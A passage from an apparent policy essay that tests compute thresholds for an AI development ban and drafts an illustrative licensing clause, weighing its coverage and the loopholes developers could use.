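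The threshold's good result also depends on the future system taking more than 10^26 operations to train. That is plausible, since Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But suppose the system would take 5 × 10^27 operations with today's methods. If that requirement fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would be about 6 × 10^25 after four years. The threshold would then miss the only system a narrow ban is meant to stop. Its total would rise to three, still the lowest in the table.

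The totals also depend on the choice of systems. Only one ordinary product in the set exceeds 10^26, but Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold would look much worse if the set included more commercial models.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is the author's own and is not taken from any bill. It is meant for a legislature with the wide aim and combines a human comparison, a rule on automated research and a compute threshold.

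> (1) No person may develop, assemble or run a restricted system without a licence.
>
> (2) A system is restricted if it:
>
> (a) outperforms leading specialists, working without AI, in most fields listed in Schedule 1; or
>
> (b) conducts AI research using over 10^23 operations a year without a competent person approving its methods in writing before each stage defined in Schedule 2.
>
> (3) A system trained with over 10^25 operations counts as restricted until the Agency has tested it and certified otherwise.
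>
> (4) Models that exchange outputs on a common task, without human review of each exchange, are one system.
>
> (5) A person who knowingly breaches subsection (1), or disobeys an order to stop, commits an offence. Other breaches carry civil penalties.

This clause gives the intended answer for all eight systems under the wide aim, provided that the public model doesn't yet beat leading specialists in most fields. Under the narrow aim, it wrongly covers three of them. The wide-aim result is weak evidence for the clause, because its author had the eight systems in mind while writing it. A fairer test would use systems that someone else chose.

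"Assemble" covers the freight firm, which trains nothing, and "run" covers people who use a dangerous model that somebody else built. However, "run" also covers a hospital that rents a system without knowing it is unlicensed. The hospital would escape prosecution because it didn't know, but it could still face a civil penalty.

The words "leading specialists, working without AI" specify which humans to compare a system with and exclude AI help. This is a high standard, so supporters of a ban may say that paragraph (a) applies too late. The comparison could also become impractical, because in ten years it may be hard to find a leading specialist who still works without AI. Schedule 1 would have to specify how the Agency chooses the specialists.

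The threshold of 10^23 operations a year excludes the university project but still covers the agent team, which uses about 2.5 × 10^24 a month, because the clause adds the experiments together. However, a small group might discover a much more efficient training method using so little computing power that paragraph (b) would not apply.

Under subsection (3), a developer without a licence has to stop at 10^25 and wait for a test. The ban therefore applies before any harm occurs, as a lawyer demands in Stress Testing Reality's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. Developers will object that they have to wait even if their model is harmless, and that an underfunded agency could ban models just by being slow. A certificate for a half-trained model also gives little evidence about the finished one, so the Agency would need to limit each certificate to a stated amount of further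 training.

Subsection (4) treats joined models as one system, so a firm can't avoid it by splitting abilities among suppliers. A firm could still try to avoid it by paying someone to glance at every message, so "review" would need the same kind of definition as "approval" does under clause 6.

The word "knowingly" keeps honest mistakes out of the criminal courts, but it also means that a developer who trains a dangerous system with fewer than 10^25 operations and never tests it may face only a civil penalty. If the legislature added a duty to test smaller models, it would have to set a size below which no testing is required.
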